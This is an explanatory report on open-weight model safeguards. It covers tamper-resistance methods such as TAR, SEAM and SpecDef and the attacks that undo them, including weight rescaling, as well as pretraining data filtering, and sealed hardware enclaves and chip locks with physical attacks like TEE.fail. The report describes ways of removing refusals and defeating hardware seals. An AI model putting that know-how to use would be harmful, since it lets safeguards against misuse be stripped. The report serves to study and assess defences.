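TAR and most similar methods are designed to resist attackers who retrain the model. Two studies from 2026 tested hardened models against tampering that takes fewer resources and involves no training, and the safeguards failed then too.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested simple attacks on models hardened with TAR and with SEAM, which is designed to make harmful training ruin the model's other abilities. Before the attacks, the hardened models mostly answered fewer than 10 per cent of harmful requests. Afterwards they answered between 16 and 96 per cent, depending on the model and the set of requests. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also reports large increases in harmful answers across three other models, including one with a safeguard meant to make it self-destruct.

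Kuo and colleagues attribute this to the harmful knowledge that remains in a model after it is trained to refuse. A defence that makes it hard to teach a model harmful knowledge is of limited use when the model already has it.

On one set of requests, the attacks got the largest SEAM model to answer 73 per cent and the corresponding TAR model to answer at most 28 per cent. Kuo and colleagues also added a training stage that simulates one of the new attacks, and report that it cut the attackers' success rates by 10 to 20 per cent. TAR does the same with fine-tuning, and the new stage could have the same weakness, since a developer can simulate only the attacks that someone has already thought of. Casper and colleagues suggest that training against a wider range of attacks might produce more general resistance, though they think training a finished model may never fully remove some kinds of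 knowledge.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends that developers test a model against all the main kinds of tampering before releasing it. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported trying hostile fine-tuning before release.

### A limit on slowing the attacker down

A run of failed defences doesn't prove that the next one will fail. Domenic Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, and colleagues have since proved a more general result about what a defence would have to do to make fine-tuning slow, and whether an attacker could undo it.

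Fine-tuning changes the weights in steps to reduce the model's error on the task the attacker wants it to learn. Each step follows the slope of the error at the current weights. The attacker can take long steps if the slope changes gradually, but if it changes abruptly, a long step may increase the error, so the attacker has to take short ones. The quantity L limits how quickly the slope can change. A larger L allows more abrupt changes, so the steps must be shorter to be safe.

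Two standard results say how many steps are enough to guarantee that training finishes:

on ground of any shape: steps = (L × d)² / ε²

on bowl-shaped ground, with the best method of its kind: steps = √(2 × L × d² / ε) − 1

In both formulas, d is the distance between the starting weights and the weights the attacker is looking for. The search stops when the steepness falls to a small number ε in the first formula, and when the remaining error falls to ε in the second.

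Suppose that 50 steps are enough for an undefended model, and that a defence makes L a hundred times larger. Under the first formula, the number of steps grows by a factor of 100², or 10,000, to 500,000. Under the second, it grows by a factor of the square root of 100, or 10, to about 500. A defender cannot tell in advance which formula is closer to the truth. Both give a number of steps that is always enough, so a particular attack may succeed in fewer.

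A defender could also try to increase the distance d, but fine-tuning starts from weights that are already close to good ones for most tasks, and Rosati and colleagues note that attempts to increase d have not worked. A defender also cannot count on trapping the attacker in a poor local minimum, because such minima are rare in large models and hard to find. The remaining option is to change L.

Rosati and colleagues built a defence called SpecDef that raises L directly. A toy model with two weights, which multiplies its input by a and then by b, shows the idea. If both weights are 1, the output equals the input, and adding 0.0001 to b changes the output by 0.01 per cent. If a is 10,000 and b is 0.0001, the output still equals the input, but adding 0.0001 to b doubles it. The second model behaves exactly like the first until someone tries to train it, when tiny adjustments to b cause large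 changes in its output.

SpecDef does this to a few layers, or stages of calculation, in a real model. It greatly enlarges some of the factors by which a layer stretches its input, and inserts another layer that shrinks the result by the same amount. This took less than 15 seconds for a model with 20 billion weights, and the model's scores on ordinary tests changed by at most about one percentage point. When Rosati and colleagues multiplied the factors by 10,000 in a Llama model that had undergone unlearning, every attempt to restore its biological knowledge with standard fine-tuning broke the model within a few dozen steps.

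SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind. This is a drawback because the freedom to adapt a model is one of the main reasons people want open weights. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions could block fine-tuning on only some subjects.

They then proved that an attacker who understands the defence can get around it. If M is the largest stretching factor in a model with n layers, the attacker can bring every factor down to the k-th root of M by adding at most (k − 1) × n layers. In the toy model, the attacker replaces one multiplication by 10,000 with four multiplications by 10. The output is unchanged, but no single factor is large enough to disrupt training. The attack makes the model about k times as large, but the protection shrinks much faster than the model grows.

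Rosati and colleagues tried this on a small model with 360 million weights after applying SpecDef to all its layers. The table shows how much larger the attacker had to make the model before fine-tuning worked again.

| Factor by which SpecDef enlarged the stretching | Growth in model size needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1 million | about 6 times |
| 10 million | about 10 times |

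In the last case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The defender can choose a larger number with almost no drawback, but making it a hundred times larger only changed the attacker's increase from fourfold to tenfold.

A companion theorem applies to any method that can raise the curvature without limit while leaving the model's answers essentially unchanged. Under assumptions that hold for most current designs, such a method must work by changing the layers' stretching factors, so the attacker can reverse it in the way just described. Rosati and colleagues conclude that no defence that relies only on slowing training can secure a model against a capable attacker.

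TAR fits this description less neatly because it also changes the model's answers, and the case against it rests mainly on the tests. The theorem also doesn't cover defences that do something other than slow training down, such as leaving dangerous material out of the original training data. Rosati and colleagues point to hardware that checks what software is running and to forms of encryption as other examples. It also doesn't address an attacker who trains a new model from scratch or teaches one to copy the protected model's answers, which no amount of curvature would prevent.

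### Whom a higher cost still deters

Defenders of this research reply that a safeguard can be worth having even if it can be broken. Qi and colleagues accept that methods like TAR may make attacks harder in some cases. Rosati and colleagues think the need for a large training budget would deter people with little skill or money, though not a government developing weapons.

Because people share modified copies, only one person or company has to pay to remove a model's refusals. This weakens the argument for making removal more expensive. Suppose a defence made it ten times as expensive to remove the refusals from GLM-5.3, which nobody has shown to be possible for a model of that size. The $4,400 that Anthropic's team spent on computing would become $44,000. Most of the hobbyists who now publish modified models would presumably give up, but a business that wants to sell access to an unrestricted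 model could treat the expense as an investment.

A higher cost could still delay modified versions. If a good modified version of GLM-5.3 had taken three months to appear instead of a few days, software companies would have had nearly three more months to find and fix the flaws that the model can exploit. Less popular models might never attract anyone willing to pay for the work, and would then stay protected from everyone except the few people able to do it themselves. These benefits depend on a defence that raises the cost many times over without spoiling the model, and none of the defences tested has done this against a determined attacker.

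For hardening to restrain misuse, the model must also be clearly better than the alternatives. Otherwise, someone who wants help with a cyberattack can choose an open-weight model whose developer did not harden it, or one like GLM-5.2 that seldom refuses such requests. The methods tested so far tend to reduce a model's abilities or make it hard to adapt, so a developer who uses them also risks losing lawful users to competitors.

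The argument from cost is more convincing for people who remove safeguards by accident. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own documents doesn't want to lose the refusals and has no reason to look for a modified copy, so such copies don't affect it. Its training is also much milder than a deliberate attack. In TamperBench, the original Llama 3 model had an average harmfulness of 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data, while a hardened version that had kept its general ability averaged 0.26.

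## Can dangerous knowledge be left out of a model for good?

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. In data filtering, the developer removes text on a dangerous subject before this stage, so the model never learns it. A user who removes a filtered model's refusals gets an assistant that tries to help but doesn't know enough, whereas refusal training alone leaves the knowledge in place.

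A filtered model has no hidden knowledge to unlock, so the user has to supply what is missing, either by training the model further or by putting the information in a prompt. The developer's decision binds everyone who downloads the model until somebody supplies the missing knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* counts training data selection as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with audits that give testers full access. The institute is not neutral on filtering, since its staff helped run the main experiment on it.

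### The Deep Ignorance experiment

That experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models from scratch, with and without filtering, to test whether filtering could keep a model ignorant of biology related to weapons. As in the tests of TAR, they used fairly harmless knowledge from neighbouring subjects as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge.

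The filter had two stages. First, a language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a simple program searched every training document for them. About 91.6 per cent of the pretraining documents passed without further checks. A small classifier then sorted the documents that contained at least two of the terms into those about the dangerous subject and those about ordinary biology. Because the classifier processed so few documents, it used only 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model did.

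The strongest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list caught. That was 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of those in a shorter final stage, which uses better and more specialised text. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96 per cent of the documents there.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once to match the unfiltered model's total.

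O'Brien and colleagues took their biology questions from the set that the TAR researchers had used, but found that a model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest answer. They therefore made two harder tests. One kept the 868 questions that three other models had failed to guess from the answer options alone. The other, with 1,076 questions, scored each possible answer separately so that the model could not compare them. The filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model on the first test, though not as low as models given a safeguard after training, and did no better than chance on the second. Filtering did not clearly reduce the models' general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

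The researchers then trained the filtered models on the 24,453 documents, going through them twice. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles also didn't restore the filtered knowledge, though it quickly undid the other safeguards.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute how much of this resistance comes from missing knowledge. In their tests of the same models, the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse without any change in what either model knew at release. Their runs lasted only 293 steps, so they provide little evidence about what happens over 10,000. But O'Brien and colleagues also thought other attacks would probably work better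 than the attacks they had tried, so their 10,000-step result covers one kind of attack and doesn't guarantee resistance to others.

### Why Anthropic and OpenAI saw smaller effects

Anthropic tried filtering at about the same time, removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). The model's score on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would give 25. The filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing, but that lead was only 8.7 percentage points to begin with. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in other subjects, but they did not test whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

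Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well in a trial and still filter poorly. A large model was the best of their classifiers at recognising harmful documents in a trial, but it was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they used it to double-check the choices of a smaller classifier. A model trained on the documents left after this filtering showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained with no filter. They suspect that the trial documents, which AI models had written, were too unlike real ones.

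OpenAI's result was more discouraging. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company reused an older model's weapons filter for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. They then trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that had not had the same cut, to stop refusing. After this training, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability.

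The most likely explanation is that OpenAI left too much in the training data. If a fact appears in a hundred documents, removing half the documents still leaves a model about fifty chances to learn it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give some support for this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained a model with 800 million weights after labelling only half of the training data, so about half of the specialist text got past the filter. On the subjects they had meant to remove, the model predicted text as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85 per cent of its training.

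Model size may also matter, since gpt-oss has about 17 times as many weights as the Deep Ignorance models. The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini is also rough, because the two models may differ in ways unrelated to biology. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering may depend on how developers do it, but they cannot say which details matter because developers rarely publish how much text they removed.

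Some developers' filters do not cover weapons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and defers filters for specific harms to future training.

### Results from larger models

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that two ways of filtering training data both became more effective as models grew. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to remove and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They removed either whole documents or only the medical words and passages within them. When they removed only the words and passages, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to a thirtyfold cut in computing.

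Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models with up to five billion weights when they removed text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger models also learn specialist facts that they can learn only from specialist text.

These figures measure how much less a filtered model learns, but not how hard it is to teach the model the missing material afterwards. The evidence on that is less encouraging. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. Biologists use such models to predict what a mutation will do, and developers of some open-weight ones leave viral proteins out of the training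 data as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues did the same with models of up to three billion weights. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, but even for the largest model, $47 to $79 of computing was enough to close it.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make relearning harder. They removed medical documents from the pretraining data and, at regular intervals during pretraining, used some of the removed documents to train the model to predict medical text less well. The table shows how much medical text each model then needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

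| Number of weights | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million |

Suppression became more effective as the models grew, while the amount of text needed to undo filtering alone stayed about the same. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel. These amounts are far below the 305 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, perhaps partly because a model can learn to imitate the wording of medical papers faster than it can learn to answer questions about them.

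These 2026 studies all used smaller models than Deep Ignorance did, and GLM-5.3 is about 46 times larger than the Deep Ignorance models. Filtering may continue to get stronger at that size, but nobody has published a test.

### Supplying knowledge through a prompt or a search

A model can use information it never learned if the prompt contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each question with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, largely prevented this. But no combination of safeguards held when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the summary.

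O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage by searching can also read it without a model, so the model may add little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a project that involves finding, comparing and applying dozens of papers, where a model could save a lot of work. However, the test only required the models to find an answer in a short text. A model that was never trained on virology might still do badly on a long project, even with access to a library.

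OpenAI included web search in its worst-case study of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the model to comply with every request, answer difficult biology questions and browse the web more effectively, because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially improved scores on tests of biological risk. The trained model beat OpenAI's hosted o3 by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high biological risk, so the comparison contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

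### Subjects that are hard to separate

Filtering works best for specialist knowledge that a model can learn only from a limited set of documents, and badly for tendencies that require no particular facts, such as producing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues cite two teams that removed toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. They suspect that a model needs some exposure to such behaviour to recognise and avoid it. Removing knowledge doesn't seem to cause this problem, since Rathi and Radford found that models with little medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions more readily than unfiltered ones.

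Hacking is a harder case than biology, and it causes the most concern with current open-weight models. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate defensive from offensive uses, because defenders and intruders need much the same knowledge. Removing documents may also not be enough. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws through practice, so a developer who wanted a model without that skill would probably have to leave out the practice too and accept a model that is less useful to people who repair software.

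A model may also work out what its developer removed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from short phrases quoted in English documents. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models combined scattered clues into knowledge that no single document contained. They are unsure whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need stricter filters.

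Stricter filters discard more harmless text. In the final training stage of Deep Ignorance, the classifier would have kept nearly half of the documents that the keyword list removed. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict filter mainly damages a model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. Developers have a commercial reason to avoid such losses. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large enough models can learn something useful even from text that developers usually throw away as junk. Removing passages instead of whole documents would reduce the loss.

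Roland and colleagues propose a way to keep the knowledge for some users. Their method adds a removable compartment to the model for each dangerous subject and directs most of what the model learns about that subject into it. A developer could keep the complete model for trusted customers and delete the compartments before publishing the weights. When only half of the training data had labels, deleting the compartments removed far more of the unwanted ability than filtering did. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has mentioned the method as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. But its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* also acknowledges that the company has not used the method in any of its Claude models and that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

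### The cost of putting the knowledge back

The cost of computing is unlikely to stop an attacker. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the hostile training in Deep Ignorance would cost about $50. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of weights, a run on a filtered model the size of GLM-5.3 would cost about $2,300, half of what Anthropic's team spent on removing that model's refusals. But the protein model with three billion weights took roughly 30 to 80 times as much computing to restore as one with 150 million, although it was only 20 times as large. A run on a model the size of GLM-5.3 could therefore cost several times $2,300, which a well-funded attacker could still afford.

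Finding the right text is probably harder, because teaching a model about weapons requires dangerous information, while removing refusals doesn't. O'Brien and colleagues note that their biology documents came from a collection that cost over $200,000 to make, including its test questions. They think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. Truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble than these stand-in documents, though nobody knows how much of it a model would need. Filtering removes documents only from the developer's own collection, so any that came from the public internet are still there.

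The first person to undo a thorough filter, then, might spend from a few thousand dollars, if they already have the text, to a few hundred thousand. This would deter most individuals, but not the well-funded attacker in OpenAI's study. As with refusals, whoever undid the filter could share the result with everyone else. But fewer people would have a reason to try, because many fans of modified copies want them for fiction or role-play and don't need the missing virology.

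An attacker can avoid the expense by using another model that already has the knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of its biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well. Even a perfect filter on gpt-oss would therefore have kept little from someone willing to download another model. Like hardened refusals, filtering protects only while the model is more capable than its competitors, unless other developers filter theirs too, by choice or because a law requires it.

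## Can hardware enforce a safeguard against the machine's owner?

Refusal training, hardening and data filtering all leave users with readable weights that they can retrain. A developer could instead supply a model that users can run but cannot read. This needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a chip meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts everything the TEE keeps in memory with keys that the operating system never holds, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains.

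Cloud companies use trusted execution environments (TEEs) to reassure customers who process private data on rented servers. These customers want protection from the company's staff and from other customers, and the company controls physical access to the servers. When a developer wants to keep a model secret from someone running it on a home computer, that same person controls physical access to the machine.

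### How a sealed model would work

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses trusted execution environments (TEEs) as a way to protect weights from attackers who have broken into a company's servers. The same hardware could also restrict a customer who runs the model on their own machine. In the strongest design, a filter runs inside the same TEE as the model.

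1. The developer encrypts the weights and publishes only the encrypted file. Anyone can copy the file, but it is useless without the key. The developer must make sure that no readable copy leaks.
2. The user's machine opens a sealed area and loads the developer's program into it. The program contains the filter and the software that runs the model. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. It must be impossible to run one program under another's fingerprint.
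3. The chip puts the fingerprint in a report and signs it with a secret key unique to that chip. This is remote attestation, which lets someone elsewhere verify what software the chip is running. It only works if nobody can get the signing key out.
4. The developer's server checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, it sends the key to the weights in a form that only that sealed area can read. The server must turn away forged reports and chips with known flaws.
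5. The sealed area decrypts the weights. A large model also needs a graphics processor (GPU), so the GPU must have a sealed mode of its own, and the connection between the two chips must be encrypted.
6. Every request passes through the filter before it reaches the model, and every answer passes through it on the way back. The program must offer no other way to reach the model.

To meet the last guarantee, the program would have to stop local users from doing much that they are used to, including fine-tuning the model, reading its internal signals, and writing the beginning of its answer. Anthropic's team had found that writing the beginning of the answer was an effective way past GLM-5.3's safeguards.

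If all six steps worked, the user would have fixed weights and a compulsory filter, much like the customer of a hosted service. But the developer would have no account to ban and no log to read, so a patient user could privately try thousands of wordings until one got past the filter. The developer could limit this by making the key expire every month and renewing it only for the latest version of the program. That would also restore the developer's power to withdraw a model, though the machine would have to go online regularly.

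Companies already sell something close to this. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in August 2025 Google made its Gemini models generally available for customers to run on their own premises, with sealed processing and built-in tools for detecting harmful content. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a later version from the cloud company Cirrascale, a server with eight Nvidia GPUs that can run without an internet connection and that the customer can own outright.

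According to Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, the weights exist only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If anyone tampers with the sealed processing, the server shuts down, records the violation and has to go back to one of the companies involved before it can work again. Driggers is describing his own product, which is designed to protect Google's property. Still, the arrangement shows that a leading company is willing to put its best weights in a customer's building if it trusts the tamper protection. The customers are banks, laboratories and government agencies, which have contracts and reputations to protect.

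A home version would need different hardware. Gomes, who favours hardware controls as an alternative to restricting open weights, notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that most trusted execution environments (TEEs) still run on a computer's main processor. In one test Gomes cites, GPUs ran the same models 12 times as fast on average. Nvidia offers a sealed mode on its data-centre GPUs, but not on gaming cards such as the RTX 5090. Gomes also points to research systems that run only the most sensitive part of the work in a TEE and most of the calculation on an ordinary GPU.

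### Encryption without a sealed chip

Some developers have tried to protect weights without a TEE. *CryptoTensors* (2025) presents a software-only encrypted file format for models. It stops someone who copies the file from using it without permission, but a permitted user's own computer decrypts the weights, so that user can inspect them. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* states that preventing people from seeing a model's weights is "not feasible on the client devices where Chrome runs".

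Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of restriction in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024). Hard locking prevents a model from working on unauthorised hardware, while soft locking only makes it slower or less efficient there. One of their soft locks stores the weights in a number format that only two widely available kinds of hardware supported. This might deter a company that wants to run a stolen model cheaply for thousands of customers, but someone who wants a few answers can tolerate a slow model.

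*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using the security chip in a phone or computer to tie a licensed copy of a model to one device, and presents the idea as new. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) discusses encrypting weights so that only authorised users can modify them, but considers such methods early-stage and technically difficult.

In principle, a computer could run a model without ever decrypting it, because some forms of encryption allow calculation on encrypted numbers. The weights would then stay hidden without a sealed chip. But Google DeepMind's paper describes these methods as too inefficient for large language models, so for now any strong protection of the weights depends on the chip.

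### Physical attacks on sealed chips

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeated hardware protections in Intel and AMD server processors. In each, they placed a small device between the processor and its memory. Two of the attacks targeted older servers that use DDR4 memory, and the third targeted newer servers that use its successor, DDR5.

| Attack | Research groups | Cost of equipment | Access needed | Hardware affected |
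|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | Intel servers with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5, and some checks on Nvidia GPUs |

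These conditions are a serious obstacle for a stranger trying to get into a data centre, but the owner of a home computer already meets all of them except affording the equipment and knowing how to use it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) says that hobbyists could build its device with second-hand parts and simple tools, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. An account quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

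TEE.fail does the most damage to the sealed-model design because it breaks the third step. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine with trusted status, which let them sign a report for any software. A developer's server would accept such a report as proof of a sealed area and send it the key to the weights. The researchers also passed off a report from an Nvidia GPU in another computer as their own. They then ran two applications, one of them an interface for a language model, that appeared to be protected but were not.

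A software update can't repair this weakness, and according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors. The weakness comes from a design trade-off. Server TEEs can protect a terabyte of memory, but they encrypt the same data in the same way each time, so an observer can learn to recognise it. Earlier TEEs for personal computers avoided this problem but could protect only 512 megabytes, less than half a per cent of the 160 gigabytes that GLM-5.3 needs even in compressed form. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the same trend, in which chipmakers gave up resistance to physical attack to make sealed computing faster.

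The manufacturers do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix, and AMD replied similarly to an attack reported by researchers from KU Leuven and other universities. This position is reasonable for products meant for guarded data centres, but a developer who relied on these chips to restrain their owners would be using them for something the manufacturers do not promise.

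Some research on protecting models makes the same exception. *LoREnc* (2026), which encrypts weights on users' devices, assumes that the keys are safe in a TEE and excludes physical attacks. So does *PAL\*M* (2026), a method for proving facts about a model to outsiders, which also excludes GPU swaps.

One defence is to accept reports only from processors known to be in secure buildings. Chuang and colleagues found that operators of several sealed services had begun doing this after learning of the attack. This defence suits a cloud company, but it would exclude every home computer, including those of the users the sealed model was supposed to restrain.

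A manufacturer could seal home machines better by putting the processor and memory in one enclosure that erases its keys when somebody opens it. Cirrascale's server already responds to some kinds of tampering. But one successful extraction anywhere is enough, because whoever extracts the weights can publish them, so a seal that is good enough for a few hundred banks can still fail as a consumer product. Suppose a developer ships a sealed model to a million homes, and each owner has a one in 100,000 chance of extracting the weights and posting them within a year. On average ten owners would do it, and the chance that nobody does is about one in 22,000. With 1,000 machines and the same odds, the weights have a 99 per cent chance of staying secret.

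### Processors that refuse unapproved models

A seal protects only the models that developers choose to put in it, and the same computer can also run a readable model. A more ambitious proposal is to build processors that run only approved models. An authority would sign each model it approves, and the chip would check the signature before running the model.

FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees), the best-developed work on building rules into chips, is relatively cautious. It would put an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks whether the chip's use complies with a set of rules. Its supporters want the rules to be changeable so that governments could agree on new ones later. Gomes suggests starting with three rules: chips would keep signed records of large training runs, the most capable models would run only on verified machines, and chips would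 have to report regularly that they still comply. A chip that missed its reporting deadline would lose some abilities but would not shut down.

Gomes also suggests that a chip in a machine kept offline could hold a licence and check it by itself. The owner could renew the licence by post or during a brief connection. If the licence expired, the chip would slow down or stop.

The second of the three rules, which is the closest to a ban on unapproved models, requires the chip to identify the model it is running. That is hard because a GPU only receives instructions to multiply and add large grids of numbers. Weather forecasts, video games and medical imaging use many of the same operations. Chromium's guidelines describe models as "layers of mathematical operations", and a single multiplication contains no information about whether it is part of a chatbot.

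The chip could check for patterns typical of language models, such as the order and size of the calculations. To avoid detection, a user could split the calculations up, change their order or mix in others, though the model would run somewhat slower. If the manufacturer made the detector more sensitive, it would start to block scientists and game developers whose programs produce similar patterns.

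Alternatively, the chip could refuse to run anything that lacks a signature. This avoids the problem of recognition, but every game and every student's first program would need approval. So would every lawful change to a model, because changing a single weight makes the signature invalid. A business that fine-tuned a model on its own documents would have to send the result to the authority and wait for approval. Gomes mentions a compromise, which is to cap the computing power available to unverified programs. However, a cap low enough to stop a useful language model would also make the card much less useful for other demanding work.

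### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia once tried to restrict what people could do with graphics cards they had bought. In early 2021, gamers could not find cards in the shops because people were buying them up to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid computer owners for doing a particular calculation. Nvidia's RTX 3060, released that February, included a limiter that detected this calculation and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia said that the chip, its built-in software and the driver (the program that connects the card to the computer) checked one another to prevent anyone from removing the limit.

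Within three weeks, Nvidia had accidentally published a test version of the driver that did not apply the limiter. The company introduced a stronger limiter on new cards that May. By August, independent programmers had recovered about 70 per cent of the full mining speed, and in May 2022 a mining company released software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. Ethereum abandoned this kind of mining in September 2022, which made the limiter irrelevant.

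Nvidia had several advantages that a regulator of AI models would lack. It had to recognise only one calculation, which was public and could not change unless the whole Ethereum network agreed. A language model can come in thousands of versions, and its user can rearrange its computations freely. Nvidia also designed the chip and wrote the driver, and it applied the limit to new products before anyone bought them.

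In other ways the comparison is too harsh on hardware controls. Mining earned money for every hour a card ran, so every owner of a limited card had a reason to want the limit gone, whereas many people who run language models don't object to their refusals. Nvidia was also trying to discourage miners from buying cards during a shortage, and a year of reduced mining may have been worthwhile, as a year's delay in removing a model's safeguards would be.

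### Why consoles and phones hold out longer

Games consoles have a better record. Microsoft released the Xbox One in 2013, and more than ten years passed without anyone publishing a way to play pirated games on it. But thirteen months after Nintendo released the Switch in 2017, researchers published a flaw in the start-up code permanently written into its processor. Nintendo corrected the flaw in new consoles but could not fix the millions already sold. A similar unfixable flaw, made public in 2019, affected iPhones released between 2011 and 2017. In the iPhone's early years, hobbyists often found ways to run unapproved apps within weeks or months of a new release. This became much rarer as Apple improved its defences.

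When a game console starts, code inside its processor checks the signature of the next program, which checks the one after that, and so on up to the game. The console refuses anything unsigned, without having to analyze what the program does. Buyers accept this because they want the console to play games the manufacturer has approved. Microsoft let Xbox One owners run their own programs in a separate mode, which gave hobbyists less reason to attack the rest of the system. A graphics card sold for general computing would lose much of its purpose if it ran only signed programs.

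Console owners also depend on the manufacturer for new games, online play and security updates, which it can refuse to provide for a modified console. In many countries, the law also punishes people who break a console's locks. An open-weight model is complete when the user downloads it, so it gets no worse if its developer refuses to deal with the user again, although a newer model may eventually make it less attractive.

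The largest difference between a console and a sealed model is what an attacker gains. Someone who breaks into a console can play pirated games on it, but other owners have to modify their own consoles to do the same, which may mean opening the case. Someone who extracts the weights of a sealed model can share a file that works on any sufficiently powerful computer. A sealed model is therefore more like a film than a console. The film industry encrypted its DVDs, but by 1999, about three years after the first players went on sale, anyone with a computer could find software to copy them.

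### Chip location checks

Governments have shown more interest in where chips are than in which models run on them. American lawmakers want to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips into China. The US Department of Justice broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025, according to Gomes.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would add checks on advanced chips shipped abroad. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a draft under which the checks could be inspections, company statements or signals from the chips.

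A server can estimate the maximum distance to a chip by timing its reply, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the server sends a question and receives the signed answer 10 milliseconds later, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. However, someone who had extracted the chip's signing key could answer from a different machine closer to the server, so the check depends on the same kind of secret that TEE.fail exposed in Intel's processors.

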